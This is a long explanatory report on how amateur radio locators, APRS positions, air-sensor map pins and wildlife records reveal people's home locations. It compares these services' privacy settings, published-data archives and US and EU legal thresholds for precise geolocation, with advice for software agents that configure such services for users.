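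QRP Labs' *My QTH is many km wrong in the WSPR map* uses DM04TB, in Beverly Hills, as an example. D is the fourth letter, so the field's western edge is three 20-degree steps east of the 180° meridian, at 120° W. M is the thirteenth, so the southern edge is twelve 10-degree steps north of the South Pole, at 30° N. The digits 0 and 4 narrow the location to the square between 120° and 118° W and between 34° and 35° N. T and B narrow it further to a cell 5 minutes of longitude wide and 2.5 minutes of latitude high (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree).

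The table gives the sizes at 52 degrees north, roughly the latitude of The Hague, where a degree of longitude covers about 68 km. The last two columns use the same population densities as before, 2,000 and 2 people per km².

| Characters | North–south × east–west | Area | Farthest point from the centre | Residents, city district | Residents, open country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 111 × 137 km | 15,200 km² | 88 km | a whole region | 30,000 |
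| 6 | 4.6 × 5.7 km | 26 km² | 3.7 km | 53,000 | 53 |
| 8 | 463 × 570 m | 0.26 km² | 370 m | 530 | fewer than 1 |

Six characters are therefore coarser than a coordinate with two decimals, and eight are somewhat finer. Some programs accept ten, which narrows the cell to about 19 by 24 metres, the size of a house and its garden.

Unlike a pair of coordinates, a locator also shows how precise it is. Readers can see that DM04 is not a street address, but that protection is lost once a program converts the locator into coordinates and discards the original.

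### WSPR sends four characters and may publish six

Amateur radio operators use WSPR (Weak Signal Propagation Reporter) to find out how far a very weak signal can travel. A transmitter sends a two-minute message, and receivers around the world upload what they decode to the website WSPRnet. The message carries only 50 bits of information, which encode the call sign, a four-character locator and the transmitter's power.

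The locator is short to save space. Numbering the 32,400 four-character squares takes 15 bits, while numbering the 18.7 million six-character cells would take 25. Users of Wsprry Pi, a WSPR transmitter for the Raspberry Pi, therefore enter four characters on its setup screen for normal messages, according to *Configure WSPR*.

Four-character locators are precise enough for the usual purpose. A map that places a station at the centre of its square is wrong by at most about 90 km, which is 0.7 per cent of a 13,000 km path. Even if both stations are at the far corners of their squares, the distance is wrong by less than 1.5 per cent. For a contact over 50 km, four-character locators are useless, since both stations may be in the same square and appear to be no distance apart. Six characters reduce the error to at most 3.7 km at each end, or about 15 per cent of the 50 km path in the worst case.

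WSPRnet can publish a six-character location even when the transmitter sends only four characters. Many hams also receive WSPR signals, and the receiving program has its own location field. If the user enters six characters there, WSPRnet stores them with the call sign. It then adds the missing two characters whenever someone reports the user's four-character signal, "for the rest of eternity", according to QRP Labs. An agent that gives the transmitter a four-character location can therefore still expose the six-character one by entering it in the receiving program.

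QRP Labs presents this as a solution for newcomers who complain that the map shows them in the wrong place, and describes how to upload a dummy report so that WSPRnet will store the longer locator. If a user asked an agent why the map is 60 km out, the agent would probably find this advice, and following it would narrow the user's published location to an area 1/576 the size. The agent should first explain that the marker is in the middle of a large square and ask whether the user minds.

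WSPR Live keeps a public copy of every report since March 2008, about 2.7 billion in all, with both stations' call signs and locators. Anyone can query it without an account. It also lists coordinates for the centre of each locator's cell. Its sample record gives them to three decimals, although the cell is several kilometres wide, so a program that reads only those columns would mistake the centre of the cell for the station's exact location.

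AI assistants can also search the archive for recent reports by call sign or grid square, using qso-graph's *wspr-mcp*, released in October 2026. Each query covers at most 72 hours, to limit the load on the volunteers' server, but the database behind it has the full history.

### PSK Reporter asks for more than it needs

PSK Reporter does a similar job for other digital signals, most of them now in FT8, a popular format for short automated exchanges. PSK Reporter's *Digimode Automatic Propagation Reporter* tells users to enter at least six characters so that the map shows their location more accurately. The extra accuracy helps people compare nearby stations but does almost nothing for the long paths that many users want to see, so an agent can treat the six-character minimum as a preference.

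Some tasks need little location precision. For example, one of the site's own services recommends the best frequency for the user's area using only the two-letter field, which is more than 1,000 km across at 52 degrees north. If the request leaves the field out, the service estimates a location from the IP address.

PSK Reporter keeps reports for longer than its map displays them, which is from 15 minutes to 24 hours depending on the menu setting. By 2018 the database held 2.6 billion reports, most of them stored offline, according to the site's founder, Gladstone (2018), in *Pskreporter.info & FT8*. The site keeps them for research on the upper atmosphere and because licensing authorities use them in investigations. Other people can save their own copies from downloadable files or from mqtt.pskreporter.info, a live feed that they can filter by call sign or grid.

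Gladstone's slides list "They turned it on once, and forgot about it" as one reason people contribute. An agent makes this more likely, because the user may never have seen the settings page.

Users also disagree about whose location the field should hold. In *Spotters using KiwiSDR*, Andy G7IZU (2025) asked whether people who listen through a remote receiver enter the receiver's location or their own. Gladstone replied that they should enter the antenna's location, since that shows where the signal arrived. An agent that copies the location of the user's laptop could therefore corrupt the data and reveal where the user is.

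Someone who only listens does not need a licence and can report under a label such as W/SWL/BOSTON, where SWL stands for shortwave listener. No register links such a label to a name. The listener has good reason to choose a locator no more precise than the label, because a six-character locator would narrow the location from Boston to a few neighbourhoods.

### APRS puts a name on a trace

Positions on APRS, a network that hams use to send short data messages, are much more precise. A car or home station broadcasts its position by radio, and volunteers' receivers forward the message to the internet. The standard format gives latitude and longitude in degrees, minutes and hundredths of a minute. A hundredth of a minute of latitude is about 18.5 metres, which is precise enough to pick out a house. An optional extension adds digits that refine the position to about 30 centimetres.

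The sender can blank out the last digits of a position, starting from the right. *Time and Position Formats* in the APRS Protocol Specification defines four levels of blanking, shown here at 52 degrees north.

| Digits blanked | Latitude stated to | North–south × east–west | Residents, city district | Residents, open country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 minute | 18.5 × 11.4 m | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
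| 1 | 0.1 minute | 185 × 114 m | 42 | fewer than 1 |
| 2 | 1 minute | 1.9 × 1.1 km | 4,200 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 minutes | 18.5 × 11.4 km | 420,000 | 420 |
| 4 | 1 degree | 111 × 68 km | a whole region | 15,000 |

The specification is inconsistent about what the blanks mean. One passage describes a box like those in the table, while a later one requires a circle whose radius is the stated step in nautical miles. For a position stated to the minute, the circle covers about 11 km² and the box about 2 km². If the software just drops the true digits, an observer can assume the true position is inside the box, so an agent should judge the user's protection by the smaller area.

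A blank shows that the sender left something out, but only if the software handles it correctly. McNeill (2026) noticed in *iOS bug report* that the iPhone app for aprs.fi, a widely used APRS map, filled the hidden digits with zeros, so other stations couldn't tell a deliberately coarse position from an exact one. The fault resembles the one that sent strangers to the Kansas farm, since the zeros mark a precise spot where the sender probably isn't. An agent can catch this by reading the raw message after changing the setting.

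On aprs.fi, anyone can enter a call sign and see where the station has been. The site deletes positions within two years, but not on request, because its operator can't verify who is asking. Anyone with an account can also export up to 30 days of data at a time, according to aprs.fi's *Exporting data*.

A tracker in a car produces the same kind of trace that Krumm collected from drivers, but with the owner's call sign attached. The call sign identifies the owner, and the place where the car stops at night suggests their address. An operator who listed a post office box in the register to hide their home address can still reveal it by driving home with the tracker on.

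Hams can add the tag NOGATE or RFONLY to ask other stations not to forward a message to the internet. aprs.fi's *FAQ* warns that some stations may not obey, and that "the only guaranteed way is not to transmit it". An agent could set a tracker to stop transmitting near home, much like a fitness app's privacy zone. But the trace would eventually reveal the edge of the silent area, so the user would do better to turn the tracker on some distance from home.

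### Shared receivers on the internet

Some hobbyists let strangers use their radios through a web browser. Many of these receivers are KiwiSDRs, small radios with a built-in GPS clock, and KiwiSDR's website links to public lists and maps of them. *KiwiSDR a brilliant new map portal* (The SWLing Post, 2020) describes one map where each site has a pop-up with details of its antenna, number of users and GPS clock. At least one service checked every site hourly and kept a history of each site's signal quality (Robinett, 2019).

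A listener choosing a receiver needs to know only its region. But several KiwiSDRs can also be used together to locate a transmitter, by comparing to within microseconds when its signal reaches each one. If a receiver is listed 3.7 km from its true position, the worst case for a six-character grid locator, the timing could be off by 12 microseconds. An owner who wants to take part has to provide a precise location.

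Aircraft-tracking networks have the same conflict. FlightAware resolves it by publicly showing only one or two decimal places of a site's coordinates, according to users in the forum thread *Site Location Dot way different to my Manually Set Site Location*. If a receiver list can't show the public a less precise location than the one entered, the agent should ask whether the owner wants to help locate transmitters before entering a grid locator longer than four characters.

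Publishing precise coordinates is harmless for some sites. KFS, a receiving station on a cliff above the Pacific, publishes an eight-character locator, coordinates to the second of arc, and instructions for finding it on a satellite map. An agent shouldn't follow that example when configuring a receiver in someone's attic.

### From call sign to address

The US register makes it especially easy to link a call sign to an address. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mailing and email addresses* requires every licence to show the holder's name, mailing address and email address. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) publishes the name and mailing address in its online database but keeps the email address private, according to *FCC Licensee Privacy* from ARRL, the national association for US amateur radio operators. The FCC also offers the amateur records as bulk files, according to its *Updates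 to Field Definitions* (2024), so anyone can match a whole map of call signs to addresses at once.

US hams can avoid listing their home by giving a post office box or work address, according to the FCC's *Universal Licensing System* help page. This works best for people who do it before their first licence, because the public database has included archived versions of active licences, which can show an earlier home address. The FCC turned down requests to remove these versions because its rules required public access. ARRL's *FCC Proposes to Make Past Amateur Radio Address Information Private* reports a plan to change this, but hiding the old records would not erase copies people have already downloaded.

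QRZ, a call sign directory, updates its copy of the FCC's licence records every night. It will hide a licence holder's street address from casual visitors on request, but the address remains in the FCC's database.

Other countries publish less. The British regulator, Ofcom, does not put hams' home addresses in a public register, and the Radio Society of Great Britain's call book lists only people who agree to appear. Germany publishes a list of call signs with names and addresses, but holders can opt out. A British or German call sign therefore might not lead to an address, and an agent has to check the user's entry to find out.

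### What a locator adds

A field's added disclosure is what an observer can learn from it beyond what is already public. For a home address, a simple way to measure this is to compare how many homes could be the operator's before and after the agent publishes the locator.

The table compares three hams who live in a city district with 2,000 people per km² and 2.5 people per home. The first has a home address in the register. The second has a post office box in the same city, which has 80,000 homes. The third appears in no register, so an observer knows only the country, which has 25 million homes. A four-character grid square around the city is assumed to contain 1.2 million homes.

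| Already public | Homes possible at first | After 4 characters | After 6 characters | After 8 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home address | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Post office box in the city | 80,000 | 80,000 | 21,000 | 210 |
| Country only | 25 million | 1.2 million | 21,000 | 210 |

For the first ham, a coarse locator protects very little, and an agent that insists on four characters only makes the map less accurate. For the third, the locator may be the main disclosure. The second lists a post office box, but an eight-character locator would still narrow the search to a small area around the home. In open country, even six characters would leave only about 21 homes, and a large antenna can make one of them stand out.

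A name narrows the search much further. Suppose a club website gives the third ham's name, and one person in 10,000 shares it. A four-character square with three million residents would contain about 300 people with that name, while a six-character city cell would contain about five. Someone could then look up their addresses in a directory that lists them by name.

A locator can still reveal something new about a ham whose address is public. The register may show a previous home while the map shows the current one. A timestamped report from a holiday cottage suggests that the house in the register is empty. The comparison therefore has to cover both the user's current location and their home, and an agent should not update the locator automatically when the user travels.

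### The Radioberry dispute

In October 2025, amateur radio operators argued over the software for the Radioberry, a small radio that plugs into a Raspberry Pi, because it had published data without giving users a full choice. The software sent data to the developer's website, which displayed some of it on a public page. The data sent included the computer's MAC address, which identifies its network hardware, and the user's call sign and locator if they had entered them.

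In *Using the DL1YCF version of PiHPSDR with the RadioBerry*, M0AWS called this "spyware", a security risk and a clear breach of data protection law. M0AWS wrote that users were not told about the collection during installation and could not opt out. M0AWS published a modified version with the reporting code disabled.

MW1CFN (2025), in *Radioberry*, reported a different account from the developer, in which the software let people enter a call sign and locator on first use or decline, and few had entered them. According to a notice on the project's wiki, a Radioberry connected to the internet would be "registered" and linked to the public page. The developer also objected that nobody had raised the matter privately before accusing the project of spying, although M0AWS later claimed to have tried.

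The MAC address was the only item users could not decline to share. The developer conceded that collecting and publishing it was "bad" and removed the column as soon as MW1CFN got in touch. The rest of the page stayed public, including old entries, and MW1CFN could not tell whether the software was still collecting MAC addresses privately.

MW1CFN rejected the word "spyware", since the collection was neither secret nor malicious, but still thought the developer had no good reason to publish the data. That seems fair, because a notice on a wiki is easy to miss, and users who read it could refuse only by keeping the device offline or using other software. Beside a call sign, the MAC address tied a particular computer to a named person. It could also link later entries from that computer even if the owner left the other fields blank, though on its own it would not lead a stranger to anyone's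 house.

MW1CFN admits that a ham might well fill in the optional fields, thinking that a reporting map such as WSPR needed them. An agent with the user's call sign and locator in memory could easily make the same assumption, so it should leave an optional field empty until it knows which feature uses the value.

Even with both fields empty, the program would still have sent the MAC address. An agent can check for this kind of reporting by reading the source code, if it is available, before running a program, or by watching what the program tries to send. M0AWS found the Radioberry's reporting code in a file named register.c. According to MW1CFN, John Melton, who develops another version of the radio software, confirmed that neither his version nor DL1YCF's gathers or publishes such data. An agent could have installed either of those instead.

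## Air sensors and wildlife records: maps made by volunteers

Running an air sensor requires no licence, so no public register links sensors to names the way the US amateur radio register does for call signs. The map pin is often the main clue to where the owner lives. Chung and Rohr (2026), in *PurpleAir Sensor Deployment Trends and Uncertainties*, counted 17,474 outdoor PurpleAir sensors with public coordinates in the United States, about 59 per cent of which had been on the public network for more than three years.

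Bowser, Shilton and colleagues (2016) note in *Accounting for Privacy in Citizen Science* that volunteers who collect data for citizen science projects don't typically express privacy concerns, even though the data includes their locations. An agent that waits for the user to object will usually publish the exact location.

### From the sensor to the map

A PurpleAir owner connects the sensor to the home Wi-Fi, then fills in a web form. PurpleAir's *Sensor WiFi and Registration* explains that the form estimates a starting position from the browser's location, if available, and the owner drags a red marker from there. The owner also names the sensor and makes it public or private.

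PurpleAir lets owners put the marker wherever they like, but the *PurpleAir PA-II Installation Guide* from South Coast AQMD, the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles area, tells them to drag it to the sensor's location. The guide also says that a public listing shares only the location and the data, and no personal information, but the location of a sensor on someone's porch is personal information. An agent that finds this guide before PurpleAir's own pages would probably place the marker at the sensor's exact location and tell the user that no personal information had been shared.

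The form also has a setting called Data Processor #1, which sends the readings to Weather Underground, a site that maps people's own weather stations. Owners who don't want to appear on that map have to change the setting to "None", and PurpleAir says that most people don't change this part of the form. An agent that accepts the defaults therefore puts the house on two maps. If the user later asks for a less precise location, the agent should check both maps.

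A private PurpleAir sensor appears only to people who have its special link or log in with the owner's email address. According to Home Assistant, a program for running a smart home, a sensor must be public for its PurpleAir integration to detect it. An agent asked to "get the air sensor working" might therefore make the sensor public to clear an error message. It should first look for a way to read the sensor over the home network and, if there isn't one, ask the user before making the sensor public.

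Paku, an app that displays PurpleAir readings, accepts private sensors but warns that their locations may then be visible to its other users. An agent that adds a private sensor may therefore expose a location the owner chose to hide.

### How far owners move the pin

In *Can you blur the location of a Purple Air device?*, stevie (2020) asked on behalf of prospective buyers who were worried about sabotage or retaliation by a local industry. One reply described surveyors for polluting companies who had trespassed on private land and reset the sensors, though this was very rare. PurpleAir's staff recommended putting the map pin at the nearest intersection or in the middle of a road.

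How well moving a sensor's map pin hides the house depends on the street. Suppose houses stand every 20 metres along both sides of blocks 160 metres long. Each intersection is the nearest one for about 32 houses, a reasonable number to hide a small sensor among if it isn't visible from the road. A pin in the road directly outside the house narrows the location to the few houses on either side. In open country, the nearest intersection may be a kilometre away and still have only one house near it.

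Many sensor owners seem to move their map pin only a few steps from the true location. In *Accuracy/Resolution of Location Data*, stsameret noticed indoor sensors mapped in the street or at the edge of a park, often within 5 to 10 metres of a building. An indoor sensor can't be in the street, so anyone viewing the map can tell the pin is wrong and would naturally guess the nearest building. Moving the pin to another block hides the location much better.

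Moving the pin hides the house from people who look at the map, but the sensor still connects to PurpleAir from the home network. In *can we use a purple air through a vpn*, users discussed routing the sensor through a VPN, which would hide the home IP address. Most users with an ordinary home sensor probably don't need to do this.

### Old pins and old readings

According to PurpleAir, sensors that go offline stay on its map permanently as grey markers. The default setting hides sensors that haven't reported for seven days, but anyone can see them by changing the setting to "All-time".

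An owner who moves house can ask PurpleAir's staff to archive the sensor, which ends its registration and starts a new one. The old readings stay attached to the old location, because researchers need to know where each measurement came from. PurpleAir also recommends archiving a private sensor before making it public, especially if the owner has used it in several places.

Making a public sensor private also makes its past data private, according to a reply in *How to remove broken sensor from the map?* If a user wants an old address off the map, an agent should therefore try switching the sensor to private before anyone archives it, then check the map with "All-time" selected to see whether the marker has gone.

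Making an existing pin less precise also offers some protection. According to *API Fields Descriptions*, PurpleAir's API doesn't return coordinates with historical readings, so a program that requests last year's data can't get last year's pin with it. But anyone who downloaded the coordinates earlier still has them. Chung and Rohr downloaded coordinates for the whole country for a legitimate study, and a less scrupulous user could have done the same.

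### Sites that do some of the hiding

PurpleAir relies on owners to think of masking a sensor's location and to decide how much to mask it. Clarity's *How to make your air quality data public on OpenMap* describes a more careful design for monitors provided to organisations. Locations are private by default. To publish one, a member of the organisation has to turn on sharing and enter a public name, which can differ from the internal one. A "Hide address" switch, off by default, withholds the exact address and street view. Hiding the address may not move the marker, so an agent should check the public map afterwards.

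iNaturalist, where people post photographs of plants and animals, can obscure a location itself. A user can leave a record open, obscure it or make its location private. The site also obscures many threatened species automatically, mainly to protect them from collectors and poachers. An obscured record appears at a random point in a cell measuring 0.2 degrees on each side. At 40 degrees north the cell is about 22 by 17 km and holds about 760 people even in open country, at the density used earlier. The cell stays the same for every record from one place, so averaging many records leads only to the middle of the cell.

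Automatic obscuring is meant to protect the species and protects the observer only incidentally. Someone who photographs common moths at their porch light every week and leaves the records open reveals where they live and which evenings they were home. Obscuring only the rare species can also fail if the user posts an open record from the same walk, since the two were probably close together. iNaturalist therefore hides the exact date of an obscured record from other users. An agent uploading a batch of photographs should set those taken in the user's garden to "obscured", even though the site has no reason to obscure those species.

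Radmon, a map of home radiation monitors, positions each pin using a place name or address typed in by the owner. In *Correcting your map pin location and station information*, NW8R reports finding no setting for coordinates and learning from the site's operator that Radmon looks up the typed text in Google Maps. A street address would put the pin on or near the house, while a town name would probably put it in the town centre. A free-text field can therefore reveal as much as a pair of coordinates, though less obviously. It also makes it easy for owners to give only a vague location, and an agent shouldn't "correct" the pin with exact coordinates, as NW8R did, unless the owner wants that.

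Sensor.Community, formerly luftdaten.info, maps readings from thousands of do-it-yourself stations. Home Assistant's *Sensor.Community* page lists two reasons to use its data, which are to follow the air quality at a nearby public station and to display readings from one's own. Someone who only wants to follow a nearby station doesn't need to publish anything. Someone who wants to display their own readings may not need the public map either, because the sensor has its own web interface.

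### Who masks a PurpleAir sensor

Yue Lin, a geographer at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and two colleagues studied masking by PurpleAir owners across the United States in *Citizen Science and Geoprivacy* (The Professional Geographer, 2026). According to Keister's (2026) summary for the university, owners in cities masked less than owners elsewhere. Masking was also less common in neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more education and older residents, and in those with larger shares of non-white and Hispanic residents. Keister doesn't report the size of these differences.

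The result for cities was surprising because earlier studies of phones and wearable devices had found more masking there. Lin suggests that sensor owners in cities feel "hidden in the crowd". The result for ethnicity also goes against an earlier prediction. Seidl and Jankowski had studied how often people give a false address, leave out part of an address or move a point on a map, and Seidl later predicted more masking by people under heavy surveillance. Lin partly attributes the lower rate in communities of color to environmental activism. That makes sense, since a sensor meant to document pollution on a particular street is of little use if the map shows it somewhere else.

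The crowd explanation is weaker, at least as a description of the real risk, because living in a city of two million doesn't hide an owner whose pin is on the roof of a detached house. City owners may still feel safer, which could be enough to explain what they do.

The method for detecting wrong pins is also a problem. Lin's team mapped the median "position rating", a score from zero to five stars that PurpleAir publishes for each sensor, so the study probably used this rating to measure masking. In the thread that Alisha_Jimenez started, PurpleAir's staff explain that a Google service receives the sensor's IP address and estimates a location, which PurpleAir then compares with the pin.

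If Google's estimates miss by kilometres, like those of the IP databases that Nabi and colleagues tested, the rating can't detect a pin moved to the next street. It may also make rural owners who placed their pins accurately look as if they had masked their locations, because a rural internet connection may appear to come from the provider's nearest town, while a city connection appears to come from the right city. This error would produce part of Lin's result even if everyone placed their pins exactly.

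A software fault adds to the doubt, because one owner in the thread had placed a sensor accurately and still got zero stars. PurpleAir traced the problem to firmware versions 7.03 and 7.04, and the sensor then received five stars. The owner had also found four zero-star sensors near Lahaina, Hawaii, all running version 7.04. Whether the fault affects Lin's comparison depends on when the team collected the ratings and where the faulty versions were common.

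Schools offer a fairly simple test, since many have PurpleAir sensors and little reason to hide them. If rural schools also have lower ratings than city schools, most of the gap comes from the measurement. If the ratings are about the same, rural homeowners probably do move their pins more often. Someone could also ask the owners. Until then, the study shows only that city pins agree better with the network's estimate, not that city owners care less about privacy.

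The demographic results also describe neighbourhoods, and the people who buy sensors may differ from their neighbourhood's average. For example, the only sensor in a poor neighbourhood may belong to its richest resident. Chung and Rohr cite research showing that sensors cluster in areas with higher incomes and more education.

### What a moved pin costs researchers

The harm from moving a pin depends on how quickly the air changes from place to place. Wildfire smoke often covers a whole region. *Correction and Accuracy of PurpleAir PM2.5 Measurements for Extreme Wildfire Smoke* compared PurpleAir sensors with reference monitors, including at three sites where the two were up to about 3 km apart, farther than usual. Hourly readings at those sites still agreed closely, with an R² of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. At sites with the instruments side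 by side, R² ranged from 0.54 to 0.97.

Near a local pollution source, a distance of 100 metres can matter more than 3 km does in smoke. Chung and Rohr compared a PurpleAir sensor near an airport with an official monitor about 100 metres away and found a correlation of only 0.231 (an R² of about 0.05) between their daily averages. They compared a single pair of instruments of different types, so distance may explain only part of the disagreement. Neither study directly tested how moving a sensor's pin on the map changes an estimate of people's exposure.

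A short calculation gives a rough idea of the damage. Suppose a researcher wants to know how fast pollution falls with distance from a source. If owners move their pins in random directions, the stated distances become noisy, and the measured decline looks flatter than the real one. The share of the true slope that remains is:

share kept = s² / (s² + D²/2)

Here D is the distance each pin moves, and s is the standard deviation of the sensors' true positions along the line on which pollution changes. The formula assumes that pollution changes at a constant rate along this line. D² is halved because only the part of a move that lies along the line matters.

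In the table, s is 200 metres for a roadside study, 1 km for a comparison of neighbourhoods in a small city, and 100 km for a regional smoke map. The table also gives the number of people living within the distance moved, at the two population densities used earlier.

| Pin moved by | Residents, city district | Residents, open country | Slope kept beside a road | Slope kept in a small city | Slope kept on a smoke map |
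|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 63 | fewer than 1 | 89% | over 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1 km | 6,300 | 6 | 7% | 67% | nearly 100% |
| 5 km | 160,000 | 160 | under 1% | 7% | 99.9% |

A sensor that serves only a smoke map can therefore have a pin several kilometres off with almost no effect on the map's usefulness. In *Sensor Location Obfuscation*, participants in a discussion of another volunteer network similarly suggested rounding coordinates to 0.01 degrees, about a kilometre, partly because a leading US smoke forecast uses a 3 km grid. Such rounding suits the forecast but does little to protect the privacy of an owner in open country.

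Blurring sensor locations is harder to do safely in small cities. *Four-year community-wide PM2.5 exposure characterization using a low-cost sensor network* tracked wood smoke in Keene, New Hampshire, over four heating seasons and found that readings in many neighbourhoods differed significantly from those at the official monitor. Moving a pin by a kilometre could put a smoky street's readings in a cleaner neighbourhood, and the city might offer help in the wrong place.

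Even a minority of badly placed pins can spoil a study beside a road. If one owner in five moves the pin by a kilometre and the rest leave it in place, the measured slope falls to about 29 per cent of the true one. Researchers could discard sensors with low position ratings, but that would miss pins moved by 100 metres and remove some that are correct. If masking is more common in poorer neighbourhoods, discarding sensors would also leave fewer in the places that already have the fewest.

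Researchers who know about the masking can plan for it. A network could store the exact point, publish a coarse one and give the exact point only to studies that need it. PurpleAir has only one pin for each sensor, so an owner who wants to help a roadside study has to publish the sensor's exact location. An agent can ask the user whether the sensor is for a study like that. Most people who just want to know if it's safe to open the windows can move the pin to another block without harming anyone's work.

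### What the other fields reveal

A sensor name that includes a surname or house name would let a stranger pick out the owner even if the pin were two streets away. PurpleAir says the name doesn't have to be the address, and explains that the map's search box finds sensors by name within the area on the screen. Public Lab gives its volunteers the example "Public Lab 001", which identifies the project but not the household. An agent should choose a similarly generic name and shouldn't build it from the user's account.

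Photographs can carry a higher re-identification risk than a name. IQAir's *How to claim your PurpleAir sensor* asks owners who add their sensor to IQAir's service for images of the device and its surroundings, to check that no grill or chimney is close by. Even with the location data removed from the file, the picture may show a recognisable front garden. Cropping out the garden would remove the surroundings IQAir needs to check, so an agent should let the user decide whether to send the picture.

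Moving the pin also doesn't change the sensor's readings. PurpleAir publishes air pressure, which falls by about one millibar for every 8 metres of height near sea level. In a hilly town, the pressure at a house on top of a hill may not match a pin placed at the foot. Cheap pressure sensors can easily be off by a millibar or so, so a mismatch may hint at the sensor's real location but will rarely identify it. The altitude field could give a similar hint if it doesn't change with the pin.

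Indoor readings reveal what happens in the house. The map marks indoor sensors with a black outline, and visitors can open a sensor's graph, see up to a year of daily averages and download the data. Cooking raises fine-particle levels, so regular peaks at seven in the evening suggest that someone is making dinner. A week without peaks in August may mean the family is on holiday. PurpleAir's *Why Should I Put My Indoor Sensor On The Map?* encourages owners to publish such data and cites a study of how indoor air changed during California's lockdowns, when people were at home much more.

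An approximate map location hides which house an indoor sensor's graph belongs to, except from a neighbour who already knows. Rounding the times to the day would hide the peaks at dinner time, but the graph would still show when the household was away on holiday. Private is a much better default for an indoor sensor, and the owner can still see every reading. If the user wants to contribute to research on indoor air, an agent should explain, before making the sensor public, that the graph may show when the house is empty.

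## Fixed thresholds in privacy law and phone settings

The owner of a home sensor, or an agent acting for them, has to decide how far to move a pin or how many decimals to keep in its coordinates. Lawmakers and phone makers have had to make the same choice for millions of people at once, and most have chosen a fixed distance or area. Several US states treat a location more precise than a set distance as sensitive and put extra limits on how companies use or sell it.

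### The distances in US law

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the state's definition of precise geolocation covers data that comes from a device and is used, or intended to be used, to locate a consumer within an area no larger than a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet (564 metres). The legal site Regulatory Oversight (2026) gives Virginia's radius as 1,750 feet.

The table shows the area each threshold covers and how many people would live there at the two densities used earlier, 2,000 and 2 people per km². Minnesota defines its threshold in decimal places, so the table uses the area of a three-decimal cell at 45 degrees north.

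| Rule | "Precise" means | Area | Residents, city district | Residents, open country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, Colorado | within 1,850 feet | 1.00 km² | 2,000 | 2 |
| Virginia, Maryland, Oregon | within 1,750 feet | 0.89 km² | 1,800 | 2 |
| US Justice Department | within 1,000 metres | 3.1 km² | 6,300 | 6 |
| Minnesota | more than three decimals | 0.009 km² | 17 | fewer than 1 |

Several of these rules are new. In May 2025, the Colorado General Assembly (2025) replaced a 1,750-foot definition due to take effect that October with one of 1,850 feet, in an act mostly about immigration enforcement. Maryland extended its definition to mobile devices and vehicles in July 2026, and Connecticut banned the sale of precise location data that October, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). Oregon had already banned such sales, as The Record's *Oregon passes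 geolocation kids data bill* reported. Virginia's ban began in July 2026 but covers only sales for money, while Maryland and Oregon also count sales for other valuable consideration, according to Hunton's *Virginia bans sale of geolocation data* (2026).

The Justice Department's figure, in *Precise geolocation data* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025), is part of a rule that restricts transfers of sensitive data to certain foreign countries.

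Minnesota's definition of "specific geolocation data" took effect in July 2025. The Minnesota Legislature's *325M.11 Definitions* (2024) covers coordinates with "an accuracy of more than three decimal degrees" and street addresses derived from coordinates. "Accuracy" here has to mean precision. Read literally, the definition starts at the fourth decimal place, so it would not cover three-decimal coordinates that narrow a city resident to about 17 people. Those coordinates would easily count as precise in California.

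### Two decimals may not be enough

*A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, recommends that companies wanting to stay outside the state definitions truncate coordinates to two decimal places, which it calls the "only surefire solution". The column's reason is that two decimals describe a circle with a radius of 1,111 metres, about twice the legal radius.

But 1,111 metres is the full height of a two-decimal cell, not the radius of a circle. Cells narrow towards the poles, and north of 36 degrees they cover less area than the circle in California's statute. A two-decimal cell covers 0.98 km² in San Francisco and 1.02 km² in Los Angeles. On a literal reading of the statute, a location rounded to two decimals is therefore "precise" in San Francisco but not in Los Angeles.

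Virginia's definition uses a radius instead of an area, and more than four fifths of a two-decimal coordinate cell in Virginia is within 1,750 feet of the cell's centre. A court might well accept coordinates with two decimal places in both states, but using one decimal place avoids a dispute.

The definitions also leave out much of what an agent handles. California's definition covers only data derived from a device, so it may exclude coordinates that an agent works out from a delivery address, even though they mark the same house as a GPS reading would. Minnesota excludes information that a company reasonably believes has lawfully been made available to the general public, which could include a pin on a station map. All these laws restrict what companies do with location data once they have it, so an agent can't infer from them how much a user should send.

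### What a fixed radius is good for

A radius of 1,850 feet does not reliably indicate how well a person is hidden outside towns, where the circle may hold a single household. Colorado's extra 100 feet added 12 per cent to the area, which makes little difference when the number of people inside can vary a thousandfold.

A larger radius doesn't solve this. In open country, a circle needs a radius of about 18 km to hold 2,000 people, but a circle that size would hold two million in the city. Under that threshold, a company that recorded only which city someone was in might be handling "precise" data. California's AB 1355 would have used a five-mile radius, according to Clark Hill's *California attorney general announces investigative sweep*. That circle holds about 400 people in open country and 400,000 in the city district. The bill failed in February 2026.

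There is still a good case for a fixed number. A regulator can check a company's database against it without knowing where anybody lives, and two regulators will get the same answer. A rule based on population would need a density map, a date for the map and a decision about how to treat places where people work but don't sleep. Small developers would also find it harder to follow.

A legal threshold for precise location only has to cover most of the data that could lead to someone's home, and a radius of 1,850 feet does that. Treating all coarser data as anonymous is a mistake, because a location that barely falls outside the definition can still point to a single farmhouse.

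### The EU's test of purpose

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no distance threshold beyond which location data is exempt from data minimisation. Under this principle, Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. A town name stored with a customer's account is still personal data, because it relates to an identifiable person.

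The same house can therefore call for different precision in different tools. A flight-tracking site may be able to justify collecting a receiver's coordinates to five decimal places, but the operator of a regional smoke map would struggle to do so. Article 25 also prohibits organisations from making personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people by default, unless the person concerned takes some action. This rule is directly relevant to public maps, where publication often creates the risk.

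This approach handles the farmhouse better than a radius does, but it is much harder to check because someone has to decide what the purpose is, and a company that describes its purpose as "improving our service" can make almost any precision look necessary. The duty also falls on whoever decides why and how to process the data, so it applies more clearly to the operator of a station map than to a hobbyist filling in the form.

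A legislature can combine a fixed precision threshold with a necessity test. Minnesota sets its threshold by the number of decimal places in a location's coordinates. It also limits companies to data that is adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary for purposes they have disclosed, as the Minnesota Attorney General's *Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act (“MCDPA”)* explains.

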